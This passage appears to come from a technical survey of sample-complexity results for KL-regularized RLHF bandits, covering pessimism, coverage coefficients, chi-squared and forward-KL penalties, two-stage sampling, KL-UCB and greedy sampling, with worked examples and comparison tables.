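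3. Output the Gibbs policy for the reduced rewards.

The second step, called pessimism, is to lower the estimates of uncertain rewards. A learner that can collect more data may raise them instead, because it can use the new data to correct any that were too high. With a fixed dataset it can't make that correction, so it does better to start from low estimates.

The size of the subtraction comes from the definition of D², which implies that the squared error on any response is at most D²(x, a) times the mean squared error on reference responses. That mean is about log N / n. With high probability, then, no reduced reward exceeds the true reward.

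The proof starts from the lemma's bound of η E_γ[Δ²] and reverses the argument for optimism. If the error Δ is never positive, Δ and Δ² have a non-positive covariance, so the average falls as γ rises and is highest at γ = 0, which is the best policy. Since |Δ| is at most twice the amount subtracted,

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ η E_π\*[Δ²] ≲ η D²_π\* log N / n

KL-PCB needs on the order of η D²_π\* log N / ε samples to come within ε of the optimum. Earlier results gave either the 1/ε rate or the weaker coverage requirement, but not both. When the 2024 paper's method is applied to fixed data, its sample requirement grows as 1/ε but depends on D² over all responses. The pessimistic algorithm of Xiong and colleagues needs coverage only of the best policy, but its sample requirement grows as 1/ε².

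The averaged D² can be large even when the important responses are well covered. The Gibbs policy gives every response some probability, and when responses are unrelated, each one adds exp(ηr)/Z to the average for its prompt, even if it is gibberish. Liu therefore includes only responses with enough data in the coefficient and adds a separate term to the bound, proportional to the total probability of the remaining responses under the best policy.

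### Why a factor of C\* is unavoidable

Zhao, Ji and colleagues also prove that on some problems every algorithm needs at least on the order of

min(η/ε, 1/ε²) × C\* × log N

samples, for any C\* between 2 and e^(η/4) and a small enough ε. The lower bound in the 2024 paper had no factor of C\*.

Their hard problem has many prompts with two responses each. The reference policy gives the first response with probability 1/C and the second otherwise. The second response's reward is known, and it is lower than the first's by just enough that the Gibbs policy gives the two about equally often. The first response's reward is slightly above or slightly below 0.5, independently for each prompt, and the learner must find out which.

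Suppose C = 100 and η = 20. The first response has a reward of either 0.55 or 0.45, and the second has a reward of 0.27. The best policy gives the first response 73% of the time if its reward is 0.55 and 27% of the time if it is 0.45. A learner that can't tell which reward is correct does best to choose each response half the time, which loses 0.006 in either case. Telling 0.55 from 0.45 takes on the order of 100 ratings of the first response. But the reference gives this response once in 100 samples, so the learner needs about 10,000 samples for each prompt. The factor log N comes from the number of prompts.

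Zhao, Ji and colleagues conclude that single-policy coverage is both necessary and sufficient for the fast rate, but the upper bound contains D²_π\* and the lower bound contains C\*. For linear rewards, the upper bound can exceed the lower one by a factor of up to d. On problems like the one with accuracy and clarity, the upper bound is below the value the lower bound would give. The two are consistent because the lower bound applies only to the hardest problems. Coverage is also necessary only in a limited sense, because C\* can't exceed e^η. Poor coverage therefore raises the number of samples needed by a bounded factor but doesn't make learning impossible.

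### The exact rate for unrelated responses

For S prompts with A unrelated responses each, log N is of order SA, and the general bound for KL-PCB comes to a shortfall of about ηS²A²C\*/n. The general lower bound is about ηSC\*/n. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, closed the gap. Up to logarithmic factors, the smallest shortfall that any algorithm can guarantee is

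- ηSAC\*/n when n is above about η²SAC\*
- √(SAC\*/n) when n is below this

The improved upper bound comes from a smaller subtraction. The general algorithm has to allow for every function in the class at once, which is excessive when each response has its own average. Ji, Di and colleagues subtract an amount proportional to 1/√m from the average reward of a response with m ratings. Response a to prompt x has about nρ(x)π_ref(a|x) ratings, where ρ(x) is the probability of the prompt. The lemma then gives a total of about

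η Σ ρ(x) π\*(a|x) / [nρ(x) π_ref(a|x)] ≤ ηSAC\*/n

In the mathematics example with η = 10, SAC\* is 3 × 19.3 ≈ 58. The fast rate begins at about 5,800 samples, where the guaranteed shortfall is about 0.1, or 1/η. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 58,000 samples, compared with 580,000 at the slow rate. With η = 2, SAC\* is about 12.7, and about 2,500 samples are enough for a shortfall of 0.01. These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

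The proofs of the two lower bounds need different hard problems. Under a strong penalty, the best policy gives every response some probability, so the learner has to estimate all the rewards, and each mistake adds a little to the loss. Under a weak penalty, only the top responses matter, and a problem with a single best response gives a bound of only √(SC\*/n). Ji, Di and colleagues get the missing factor of √A from problems in which a third of the responses tie for best.

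The extra factor of A mostly offsets a smaller C\*, so it does not mean that a weak penalty makes the problem harder than having none. Suppose a uniform reference policy chooses among 300 responses, of which 100 tie for best. Without a penalty, a policy that always gives the same one of those 100 is optimal, and its density ratio is 300. Even the weakest KL penalty makes the optimal policy spread its probability evenly over all 100, so C\* is only 3. Since A is 300, the product of A and C\* is 900, which is larger than 300 only by a constant factor.

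With 10^500 responses, a bound proportional to A is as useless as the √(KT) regret bound. Guarantees for language models have to depend on the reward class instead of A, and the upper and lower bounds of that kind still differ.

### What goes wrong without pessimism

Liu gives an example in which the reference policy covers the best policy well, but an algorithm that trusts its estimates fails. In bandit form, the reference policy gives one common response half the time, and that response is right 75% of the time. The other half of the time, it gives one of 10,000 rare responses, each right 50% of the time. After 10,000 samples, about 1,500 of the rare responses have appeared exactly once and were right. Their estimated reward is 1, while the estimate for the common response is about 0.75, so the algorithm prefers them.

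At η = 40, the Gibbs policy for these estimates puts nearly all of its probability on the lucky responses, and its accuracy drops from about 75% to about 50%. The best policy gives the rare responses almost no probability. Liu proves that the loss in this situation is a constant fraction of the reward range, provided η is at least of order log n. A larger dataset doesn't help if the number of rare responses grows with it.

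Pessimism prevents this. With a 5% chance of failure, the formula of Ji, Di and colleagues subtracts about 0.1 from the estimate for the common response, which has about 5,000 ratings, and about 7 from the estimate for a response with one rating. Liu doesn't know whether pessimism is necessary under a strong penalty, which itself limits how far an estimate that is too high by chance can move the policy.

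*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising during training while the true quality of the responses falls.

The earlier one-in-a-million response shows why. Suppose its true reward is 0 but the reward model assigns it 1 and scores every other response correctly. The mean squared error on reference data is then one in a million, so ordinary testing would rarely detect the mistake. At η = 20, the trained policy gives this response 99.8% of the time. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio, so a large enough estimated reward can outweigh the KL penalty for an enormous ratio.

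Huang and colleagues instead measure how well the data cover a policy π by its average density ratio:

C^π = E_π[π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)]

C^π equals 1 plus twice the χ² (chi-squared) divergence from the reference policy, when that divergence is defined with a factor of 1/2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of the reward error under π is at most the square root of the product of C^π and the mean squared error on reference data. Penalizing C^π therefore discourages policies whose reward error could be large, which is a form of pessimism that doesn't require a separate estimate of uncertainty.

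The χPO algorithm adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. It changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the density ratio. For rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under the combined penalty can raise a response's probability above its reference value by a factor of at most about 1 + ηR, compared with e^(ηR) under KL alone. With R = 1 and η = 20, the policy could raise the one-in-a-million response only to about one in 50,000, even if the response really is good.

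To match the reward of any policy π to within ε, χPO needs on the order of C^π / ε² comparisons, times factors for the reward range and the size of the policy class. Known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy in the class. Huang and colleagues' result concerns plain reward, so the slow rate in ε is expected. It also requires a penalty strength suited to π's coverage, which a developer doesn't know in advance. A default strength that works for all policies at once replaces C^π with its square in the bound.

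These results are compatible with those for KL-PCB, which has a KL penalty, but its protection comes from the second step, where it reduces uncertain rewards.

### Penalties that remove or change the requirement

The KL and χ² divergences are both f-divergences, which average f(π/π_ref) over reference responses for some convex function f. KL uses f(z) = z log z, and χ² uses f(z) = (z − 1)²/2. Zhao, Ji and colleagues proved that the bound does not depend on coverage if f is strongly convex, meaning its second derivative is at least some α > 0 everywhere. On the order of η log N / (αε) samples are then enough, without pessimism, and no algorithm can do better in general.

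The reason is the curvature of the penalty. An error in the estimated reward changes the policy less, and causes a smaller loss, where the penalty curves more sharply. For KL, the second derivative of f is 1/z, so the curvature is weak for responses that the policy gives much more often than the reference does. The lemma therefore averages over a policy near the best one, and the data have to cover that policy. With a strongly convex f, the loss is at most about η/α times the squared error averaged over the reference policy, which is the distribution the data come from.

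Zhao, Ji and colleagues tested the difference in simulations with 100 responses, 20 features and three reference policies. Under the KL penalty, reference policies with worse coverage consistently led to larger shortfalls. Under the χ² penalty, the shortfalls became nearly equal once there were enough samples. On images of handwritten digits, the differences shrank under both penalties as the sample grew, but more slowly under KL.

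But a different penalty also means a different best policy. The following table gives the probabilities in the mathematics example at η = 10.

| Response | Reference policy | Best policy under KL | Best policy under χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Right answer, faulty working | 0.25 | 0.033 | 0.625 |
| Right answer, sound working | 0.05 | 0.967 | 0.375 |

The expected reward is 0.98 under KL and 0.69 under χ². The learner needs no coverage coefficient under χ² because its target is closer to the reference policy. A developer could weaken the χ² penalty so that the best policy again gives sound working 97% of the time, at η ≈ 38, but the number of samples is proportional to η. The density ratio under a χ² penalty is at most 1 + η, so a policy that gives some response C times as often as the reference does requires an η of at least C − 1, and the number of samples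 therefore still depends on coverage through η.

Reversing the KL divergence has another effect. The forward KL penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's responses, so it mainly punishes a policy for dropping responses that the reference gives. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, study this case. The best policy is

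π\*(a) = π_ref(a) / [η(λ − r(a))]

where λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The e^η limit on C\* no longer holds. With the one-in-a-million good responses and η = 10, this policy gives a good response about 90% of the time, so C\* is about 900,000, compared with 21,600 under the usual penalty.

The forward KL divergence corresponds to f(z) = −log z. Its second derivative, 1/z², falls towards zero faster than that of z log z, so the result for strongly convex penalties doesn't apply. Using pessimism again, Zhao, Ji and colleagues get the fast rate with about η(C\*)²SA/ε samples for unrelated responses, or ηC\*D²_π\* log N/ε with a general reward class. Both bounds have one more factor of C\* than the corresponding bounds for the usual penalty. Their lower bound for unrelated responses is ηSA/ε, which has no factor of C\*, so it is still open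 how much coverage the forward penalty requires.

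## How does strong coverage remove the need for deliberate exploration?

A learner needs deliberate exploration when it might badly underestimate a good response. Its policy then rarely gives that response, so it collects too little data to correct the mistake. The usual remedy, called optimism, adds a bonus to the estimated reward of poorly explored responses, but this bonus is hard to compute for a language model. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues proved that a learner can do without the bonus if the reference policy has a small data coverage coefficient D². When D² is small, two reward functions that nearly agree on reference responses can't disagree much on any other response.

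### Two-stage mixed-policy sampling

Their algorithm collects ratings in two batches:

1. Sample m prompts, answer each with the reference policy, and collect ratings.
2. Fit a reward function r̂₀ to these ratings by least squares and compute its Gibbs policy π̂₀.
3. Sample n new prompts, answer each with π̂₀, and collect ratings.
4. Fit a new reward function r̂ to all m + n ratings and output its Gibbs policy π̂.

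The algorithm adds no bonus for uncertainty and changes the policy that collects the data only once. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with hybrid methods, which start from a fixed dataset and then update the policy for a number of rounds of order A, where A is the number of possible responses. Collecting data in two large batches also suits human feedback better, because it is expensive to collect ratings while the model keeps changing.

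For rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees with high probability that π̂ is within about ε of the optimum if

m ≈ η²D² log N and n ≈ (η/ε) log N

For rewards up to B, both numbers grow by a factor of B².

### Why two batches are enough

Least-squares fitting makes the mean squared error on reference responses about log N / m. By the definition of D², the squared error on any single response is at most D² times this mean. With m ≈ η²D² log N, this bound is about 1/η², so no estimate is off by more than about 1/η.

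When responses are unrelated, D² is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest prompt-response pair. A batch of η²D² samples therefore contains about η² ratings of that pair, and their average is accurate to about 1/η. In the mathematics example with η = 10, D² is 20, so the first batch has 2,000 samples, and about 100 of them are right answers with sound working.

An accuracy of 1/η is enough because the Gibbs policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(ηr), and an error of 1/η multiplies or divides this factor by at most e. In the earlier example, two responses had true rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the learner estimated the better one at 0.2 and then gave it only 4.7% of the time. If errors can't exceed 0.1, the worst possible estimates are 0.9 and 0.6. The policy then still gives the better response 95% of the time, so the next batch contains plenty of data about it.

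The rest of the proof uses the squared-error lemma, which bounds the shortfall of π̂ by η times the average squared error of r̂ under π_γ, a policy between π\* and π̂. The learner can't sample from π_γ, but it did sample from π̂₀. Both r̂₀ and r̂ are within 1/η of the true reward (r̂ because the final fit includes the first batch), so the reward function behind π_γ differs from r̂₀ by at most 2/η. The exponential factors then differ by at most e², and so do the sums that normalize them. No response is therefore more than e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely under π_γ as under π̂₀, which gives

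J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≲ e⁴ η log N / n

The second batch therefore needs only about η/ε samples, ignoring log N and constants. In the mathematics example, 1,000 samples from π̂₀ include about 800 correct answers with sound working, even if all three first-stage estimates are off by 0.1 in the most harmful direction.

Without the first batch, the estimates could be off by as much as 1, and the only general limit on the ratio between two Gibbs policies would be e^(2η), about 485 million for η = 10. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) accept this larger factor in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* to get a guarantee that doesn't involve D².

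### Paying for coverage once

The two batches together need about (η²D² + η/ε) log N samples. D² appears only in the first term, so coverage adds the same number of samples whatever the target accuracy ε. For η = 10, D² = 100 and ε = 0.01, the batches have 10,000 and 1,000 samples, leaving out the shared factors. A learner that used only reference data would have a bound of ηD²/ε, or 100,000, because D² would multiply the 1/ε term.

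Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound under a coverage assumption on C, the largest density ratio within a KL ball of radius 2η. The proof compares π_γ directly with the reference policy, so C multiplies the whole requirement, which becomes Cη/ε. This is still much smaller than the C²/ε² that they derive from the earlier result by Song, Swamy and colleagues. For C = 100, η = 10 and ε = 0.01, the requirement falls from 100 million to 100,000. They leave open whether C could enter as an additive term under the KL-ball condition.

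| ε | η²D² + η/ε, with D² = 100 | Cη/ε, with C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

When D² and C are equal, the additive bound is better once ε is below about 1/η. But they can differ greatly on the same problem. In the example with accuracy and clarity, D² is only about 4, but C is 1,000 because a policy in the ball can always give the response that has a reference probability of 0.1%. With η = 13.8 and ε = 0.01, the additive bound is about 2,100 and the multiplicative bound is about 1.4 million.

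The multiplicative bound becomes the smaller of the two if there are 100 equally likely prompts, each like the mathematics example, with unrelated rewards. Each prompt-response pair is then 100 times rarer, so D² rises from 20 to 2,000, while C remains 20. For η = 10 and ε = 0.01, the additive bound is 201,000 and the multiplicative bound is 20,000.

Constants can remove most of the advantage shown in the table. The proof uses 128η²D² samples in the first batch and about 2,300η/ε in the second, where the large constant comes mostly from a factor of e⁴. Under the KL-ball condition, the same lemmas give about 43Cη/ε. With D² = C = 100, η = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two-batch proof needs 3.6 million samples and the KL-ball bound needs 4.3 million, each times a logarithm. A larger first batch can restore the advantage when ε is small. Making the first-stage errors four times smaller takes 16 times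 as many samples in that batch, but it reduces e⁴ to e in the second batch, which is the one that grows as 1/ε.

### How close the bound is to the best possible

The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues, on the order of min(η/ε, 1/ε²) × log N samples, holds for any η above 4 and ε below 1/256. The proof uses a hard problem with M equally likely prompts and two responses to each. The better response varies independently across prompts, so there are 2^M possible reward functions, and log N is proportional to M.

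For η = 10 and ε = 0.001, the better response's reward in the proof is 0.08 higher. A policy that gives each response half the time then loses 0.0078 on a prompt, nearly eight times ε. The learner therefore has to identify the better response for most prompts, which takes on the order of 1/0.08² ≈ 156 ratings per prompt.

In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, Zhao and colleagues describe their lower bounds as matching. The lower bound matches the size of the second batch, but it doesn't show that a learner must take η²D² samples from the reference policy, because it has no separate term for D², which is of order M in the hard problem. The upper and lower bounds agree only when ε is below about 1/(ηD²), which is 0.001 for η = 10 and D² = 100.

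### Simulations

Zhao and colleagues tested two-stage sampling on synthetic problems with five responses. Each prompt was a random ten-dimensional vector of length 1, each response had a hidden vector of length 5, and the reward was the inner product of the two. The reference policy chose uniformly among the five responses. They repeated each trial ten times, for both ratings and comparisons.

With equal batches and comparison feedback, two-stage sampling had a much smaller shortfall than drawing the same number of samples from the reference policy alone. The strength of the KL penalty also strongly affected the number of samples needed, as the theory predicts.

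The simulations test the algorithm under favourable conditions. The rewards are linear in 50 features (ten for each response), and a uniform reference policy gives D² = 50 for ratings, the smallest possible value with that many features. The results support the claim that a second batch helps when coverage is excellent, but they don't show how the number of samples needed grows with D².

### Comparisons instead of ratings

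In the version for preference feedback, a rater compares two responses from the same policy, which is the reference policy in the first batch and π̂₀ in the second. The learner fits the reward function by maximum likelihood. For rewards up to B, the sizes of the batches become

m ≈ η²D² e^B log N and n ≈ (η/ε) e^B log N

The factor e^B arises because comparisons provide little information about large gaps in reward. When two rewards differ by B, a small change in the gap changes the probability of winning by only about e^(−B) times that amount. The factor is also the odds that the best possible response beats the worst. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is only 2.7. If raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 99% of the time, it is at least 99, and the 11,000 samples in the earlier example become about 1.1 million. At 99.99%, they become about 110 million.

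(The last step of the published proof would actually give e^(2B), because it uses squared differences between win probabilities. An earlier line uses differences between the square roots of the probabilities, and continuing from there does give e^B, up to a constant.)

The lower bound for comparisons has the same form as the one for ratings and doesn't include the factor e^B. The rewards in the hard problem used to prove it differ by less than 1/4, so the bound can't show whether e^B is necessary.

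### Removing the exponential factor

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that an algorithm can avoid exponential growth in B by choosing better opponents for its comparisons. Suppose two responses have rewards of 8 and 10. Against an opponent with a reward of 0, they win 99.97% and 99.995% of the time, so they are hard to tell apart by comparison. Against an opponent with a reward of 8, they win 50% and 88% of the time.

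The SE-POPO algorithm runs for about B intervals. Within an interval, one response in each comparison comes from a fixed opponent policy, initially the reference policy. The learner searches for a policy that beats this opponent as often as possible, using an exploration bonus based on the probability of winning instead of the reward. That policy becomes the next interval's opponent. While the opponent is far below the best policy, each interval raises its reward by at least a constant amount, so about B intervals are enough to produce a strong opponent. Once no response beats the opponent by more than 1 in reward, a policy's shortfall in reward is at most 20B times its shortfall in win probability.

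SE-POPO needs on the order of dB⁷ log N / ε² samples when preference probabilities are linear in d features. This is polynomial in B, but B⁷ is larger than e^B for any B between 2 and 21. At B = 10, B⁷ is ten million and e^B is about 22,000. The result is also for plain reward, under a penalty that becomes very weak as the number of rounds grows, and it relies on an exploration bonus. It therefore doesn't remove e^B from the 1/ε bound for two-stage sampling.

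According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), later algorithms avoid the exponential factor by optimizing preference regret, which sums shortfalls in win probability. This is a weaker goal when the opponent is poor. In the example above, a policy that always gives the response with a reward of 8 has a preference regret of about 0.0003 per round against the opponent with a reward of 0, even though its reward is 2 below the best.

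Chen and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with another model judging the comparisons. They compared SE-POPO with iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus, and with XPO, the exploration algorithm of Xie and colleagues.

| Algorithm | Win rate on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 score, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 36.1 |
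| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1 |

Deliberate exploration added less than one percentage point on held-out prompts, with the same judge as in training, and four points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark with a different judge. The small gain on held-out prompts could be because the starting model already covered good responses well, but the experiment didn't measure coverage, and three rounds may be too few for exploration to make much difference.

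In another test, Chen and colleagues compared two versions of iterative DPO. After three rounds, the win rate against the initial model was 91.2% when both responses came from the latest policy, as in the second batch of two-stage sampling, and 89.4% when one of the two came from the initial model. In the text, they also report a larger improvement in reward when both responses come from the latest policy. Their table shows the opposite, but two entries are probably swapped, since the main results for iterative DPO agree with the text.

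## Can logarithmic regret be reached without assuming coverage?

Two kinds of algorithm reach logarithmic regret without assuming coverage. One adds a bonus to uncertain rewards, and its regret depends on how many times the learner can encounter a reward that earlier data doesn't predict well, given the reward class. The other, greedy sampling, uses no bonus and relies on the randomness that the KL penalty leaves in every policy, but its regret bound grows exponentially with η. Neither bound contains a coverage coefficient, but the quantity that replaces it can be just as large.

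### KL-UCB

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues proved the first logarithmic regret bound for KL-regularized bandits that doesn't assume coverage. Their algorithm is KL-UCB, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". Each round has three steps:

1. Fit a reward function R̂ by least squares to all the ratings so far.
2. Add a bonus b(x, a) to the estimated reward of each response.
3. Sample the next response from the Gibbs policy of R̂ + b.

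The bonus depends on how much two reward functions can disagree about a response when they nearly agree on the data. Let

U²(x, a) = the largest value, over pairs g and h in the reward class, of [g(x, a) − h(x, a)]² / (λ + Σᵢ [g(xᵢ, aᵢ) − h(xᵢ, aᵢ)]²)

The sum runs over the prompts and responses the learner has already seen, and λ is a small positive constant. U² resembles the data coverage coefficient D², but uses the learner's own data in place of the reference responses. Its denominator is also a sum instead of an average, so U² shrinks as data accumulate. When responses are unrelated and λ = 1, a response with n ratings has U² = 1/(n + 1).

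The bonus b is βU, capped at 1, with β² = 16 log(NT/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. (The theorem sets β to 16 log(NT/δ), but the proof uses the square root.) With high probability, every estimate R̂ is within b of the true reward, so the optimistic reward R̂ + b is at least the true reward and at most 2b above it.

### How optimism changes the average

The squared-error lemma averages over a policy that the learner can't sample from, but that average is largest under the learner's own policy when the learner never underestimates a reward. The bonus ensures this. If Δ is the error of the optimistic reward, then in round t

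J(π\*) − J(π_t) ≤ η E_{π_t}[Δ²] ≤ 4η E_{π_t}[b²]

The last average is over the policy that supplies the next sample. The round adds little regret if the bonuses are small on this policy's responses. Large bonuses mean that the sample is informative and reduces later bonuses. We still need to bound how long the bonuses can stay large.

### The eluder dimension

The eluder dimension d answers this question. It is the largest possible value, over all sequences of T prompts and responses, of

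Σₜ min(1, U²(xₜ, aₜ))

where each U² depends on the earlier items in the sequence. The squared bonuses add up to at most about β²d, so the regret of KL-UCB is of order

η · d · log(NT/δ)

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 as a count. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of their definition. In this version, the dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for every item, some candidate function differs from the true one by more than ε on that item, even though their squared differences on all earlier items add up to at most ε². Zhao and colleagues' definition also takes into account the size of the difference on each item.

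When responses are unrelated, the first rating of each response adds 1 to the sum, the second adds 1/2, the third adds 1/3, and so on. The mathematics example has three responses, so d is about 40 after a million rounds. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) shows that the dimension, when defined as a count, is at most the number of inputs for any class, and is about the number of features, up to a logarithmic factor, when rewards are linear.

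With the summed definition, d grows as log T in both cases, so the full bound grows as log² T, which is still far below √T for large T.

A small eluder dimension doesn't require linear rewards. Li and colleagues construct classes with eluder dimension d that need a number of features exponential in d to be written as generalized linear models, which apply a fixed increasing function to a linear score.

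### Problems with several steps

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to problems with H steps, such as a conversation in which each reply affects the user's next message. The regret is then of order ηH²d log(NTH/δ), where d is the sum of the eluder dimensions of the steps. If every step has the same dimension, the regret grows as H³.

The proof uses policies that follow the learner for the first h steps and the best policy after that. Increasing h by one changes the policy at only one step, so the bandit argument applies, with the value of the best continuation in place of the reward. The error in that value is a sum of errors from up to H steps. Squaring the sum introduces a factor of H, and adding up the H changes of policy introduces another.

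This result also assumes Bellman completeness, which is stronger than realizability. It means that if we take any value function in the candidate class for the next step and compute the current step's value function from it, that function is also in the class.

### Greedy sampling

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a learner can reach logarithmic regret without the bonus. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every Gibbs policy gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. The upper limit keeps C\* below e^η. The lower limit matters here because the learner never completely stops sampling a response, however badly it underestimates the reward.

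Wu and colleagues still had the eluder dimension in their bound. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues removed it. For ratings, their algorithm is KL-UCB without the second step, and the proof has three parts:

1. By the squared-error lemma, the shortfall in round t is at most ηSₜ, where Sₜ is the mean squared error of the current estimate under a Gibbs policy π′ₜ between π\* and the learner's own.
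2. Least-squares fitting ensures that the mean squared errors of the current estimate under the t − 1 earlier policies add up to at most 72 log(2NT³/δ). No response is more than e^(2η) times as likely under π′ₜ as under any of those policies. Averaging over them gives Sₜ ≤ 72 e^(2η) log(2NT³/δ) / (t − 1).
3. The sum of 1/(t − 1) over the rounds is at most 1 + log T, so the regret is of order η e^(2η) log T log(NT/δ).

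The bound doesn't include the eluder dimension because the proof compares the probabilities of responses, which doesn't require knowing what the data on one response imply about another. The bound still depends on the size of the reward class through log N. With K unrelated responses, log N is proportional to K, so this bound is also useless when K is 10^500.

### Where e^(2η) comes from

For two reward functions f and g, the ratio between their Gibbs policies is

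π_f(a) / π_g(a) = exp(η[f(a) − g(a)]) × Z_g / Z_f

Each of the two factors can be as large as e^η. For both to reach that limit, f must assign a reward of 1 to response a and 0 to every other response, g must do the opposite, and a must be rare under the reference policy. In the mathematics example with η = 10, the largest possible ratio for a right answer with sound working is about 418,000. For a response with a reference probability of one in a million, it is about 475 million, close to the limit of e^20 ≈ 485 million.

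The proof assumes this worst ratio for every earlier policy in every round, which is very pessimistic because the policies approach π\* as the estimates improve. But with ratings, some exponential dependence on η is unavoidable.

Suppose response A is right 80% of the time, response B is right 50% of the time, and the reference policy is uniform. If A fails on its first trial, which happens 20% of the time, its estimated reward is 0. Once the estimate for B settles near 0.5, the greedy learner tries A only about once every 1 + e^(η/2) rounds, which is about 150 rounds for η = 10, 22,000 for η = 20 and 485 million for η = 40. The learner loses about 0.3 per round until it tries A again.

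KL-UCB would give the first response the maximum bonus of 1 and soon try it again. The expected regret of greedy sampling grows exponentially with η on this problem with only two responses, although the exponent is η/2 here and 2η in the bound.

### Comparisons and the uncounted response

Wu and colleagues studied comparisons in which the rater sees one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, but they count only the first toward regret. In the mathematics example with η = 10, the reference policy has a J of 0.175 and the best policy has 0.704, so counting the second response would add about 0.53 to the regret in every round. Leaving it out is reasonable when the developer pays raters to compare responses, but less so when the raters are users who wanted a good answer.

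The reference responses also provide constant exploration, so the waiting problem above doesn't arise. A short calculation suggests that e^(2η) is larger than necessary here. The lemma needs only the variance of the reward error under π′ₜ. Since one response in each comparison comes from the reference policy, the mean squared error on the comparisons is at least the variance of the reward error under that policy, so the proof can compare π′ₜ directly with the reference policy. The ratio of a response's probability under π′ₜ to its probability under the reference policy is at most e^η, and also at most 1 divided by its reference probability. In the mathematics example, the ratio is at most 20. If the reference policy covers all responses well, greedy sampling with comparisons benefits from that coverage even if the learner doesn't know about it.

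Wu and colleagues' main result is the first logarithmic regret bound for the general preference model, where the earlier rate was √T. This model allows preferences that no reward function can describe, such as when raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The learner looks for a policy that no opponent can beat, with a KL penalty on both sides, and its regret measures how badly the best opponent beats it.

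The stated bound is e^η · d · log(NT/δ), but Wang and colleagues traced the dependence on η through the proof and found a factor of ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η), which is about 10^42 for η = 10. Their own analysis reduces this factor to ηe^η (about 220,000 for η = 10) with the eluder dimension, or to ηe^(3η) log T without it.

### When greedy sampling has the better bound

For ratings, both bounds contain η log(NT/δ), so greedy sampling has the better one when e^(2η) log T is below d.

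| η | e^(2η) | e^(2η) log T for T = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 102 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 304,000 |
| 10 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 6.7 × 10⁹ |

For linear rewards, d is roughly the number of features times log T, so the logarithms nearly cancel, and greedy sampling has the better bound when e^(2η) is less than roughly the number of features. With 512 features, this requires η below about 3. Practitioners often use weaker penalties, which correspond to larger η, and greedy sampling then has the worse bound.

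The constants further weaken the bound for greedy sampling. If we allow a 5% chance of failure and ignore the size of the reward class, the bound drops below T after about 300,000 rounds for η = 1, but only after more than 10^15 rounds for η = 10.

Wang and colleagues also show that KL-UCB's regret is at most of order √(dT log(NT/δ)) for any η, even when the penalty is weak. This is the usual rate for a bandit with no penalty. Greedy sampling lacks this guarantee because a learner with a very large η may never return to a response that it has underestimated.

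### Simulations

Wang and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a problem with three prompts, three responses to each and five candidate reward functions. They ran 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds for each of ten values of η between 0.5 and 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret for small and moderate η, and KL-UCB did better once η was large enough.

They conclude that the results closely match the theory. The direction matches, but the bounds predict the change at a much smaller η. With nine prompt-response pairs and λ = 1, d can't exceed about 62 over 5,000 rounds. At η = 3, e^(2η) log T is about 3,400, so KL-UCB has the smaller bound, yet 3 is the third-smallest value of η on a scale that goes up to 2,000. The simulation suggests that e^(2η) greatly overstates the regret of greedy sampling on easy problems.

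Wu and colleagues ran simulations with six responses, comparison feedback and η = 1. Greedy sampling and optimism had similar regret curves, but greedy sampling ended with slightly more regret. Wang and colleagues, in contrast, found greedy sampling clearly better with strong penalties. The size of optimism's bonus may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues multiplied the uncertainty by 0.3 or 0.5 in their Bradley-Terry simulations, whereas the theoretical multiplier for Wang and colleagues' problem is about 15 when δ is 5%. Such a large bonus makes the learner keep exploring long after it has enough data.

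### The price of dropping the coverage assumption

The following table compares how many samples the theory requires to get within ε = 0.01 of the optimum when rewards are linear in 512 features. It leaves out constants, logarithms of T and the shared factor log N.

| Algorithm | Requirement | η = 2 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage sampling, D² = 512 | η²D² + η/ε | 2,200 | 52,000 |
| Two-stage sampling, D² = 10⁶ | η²D² + η/ε | 4 million | 100 million |
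| KL-UCB | ηd/ε | 102,000 | 512,000 |
| Greedy sampling | ηe^(2η)/ε | 11,000 | 4.9 × 10¹¹ |

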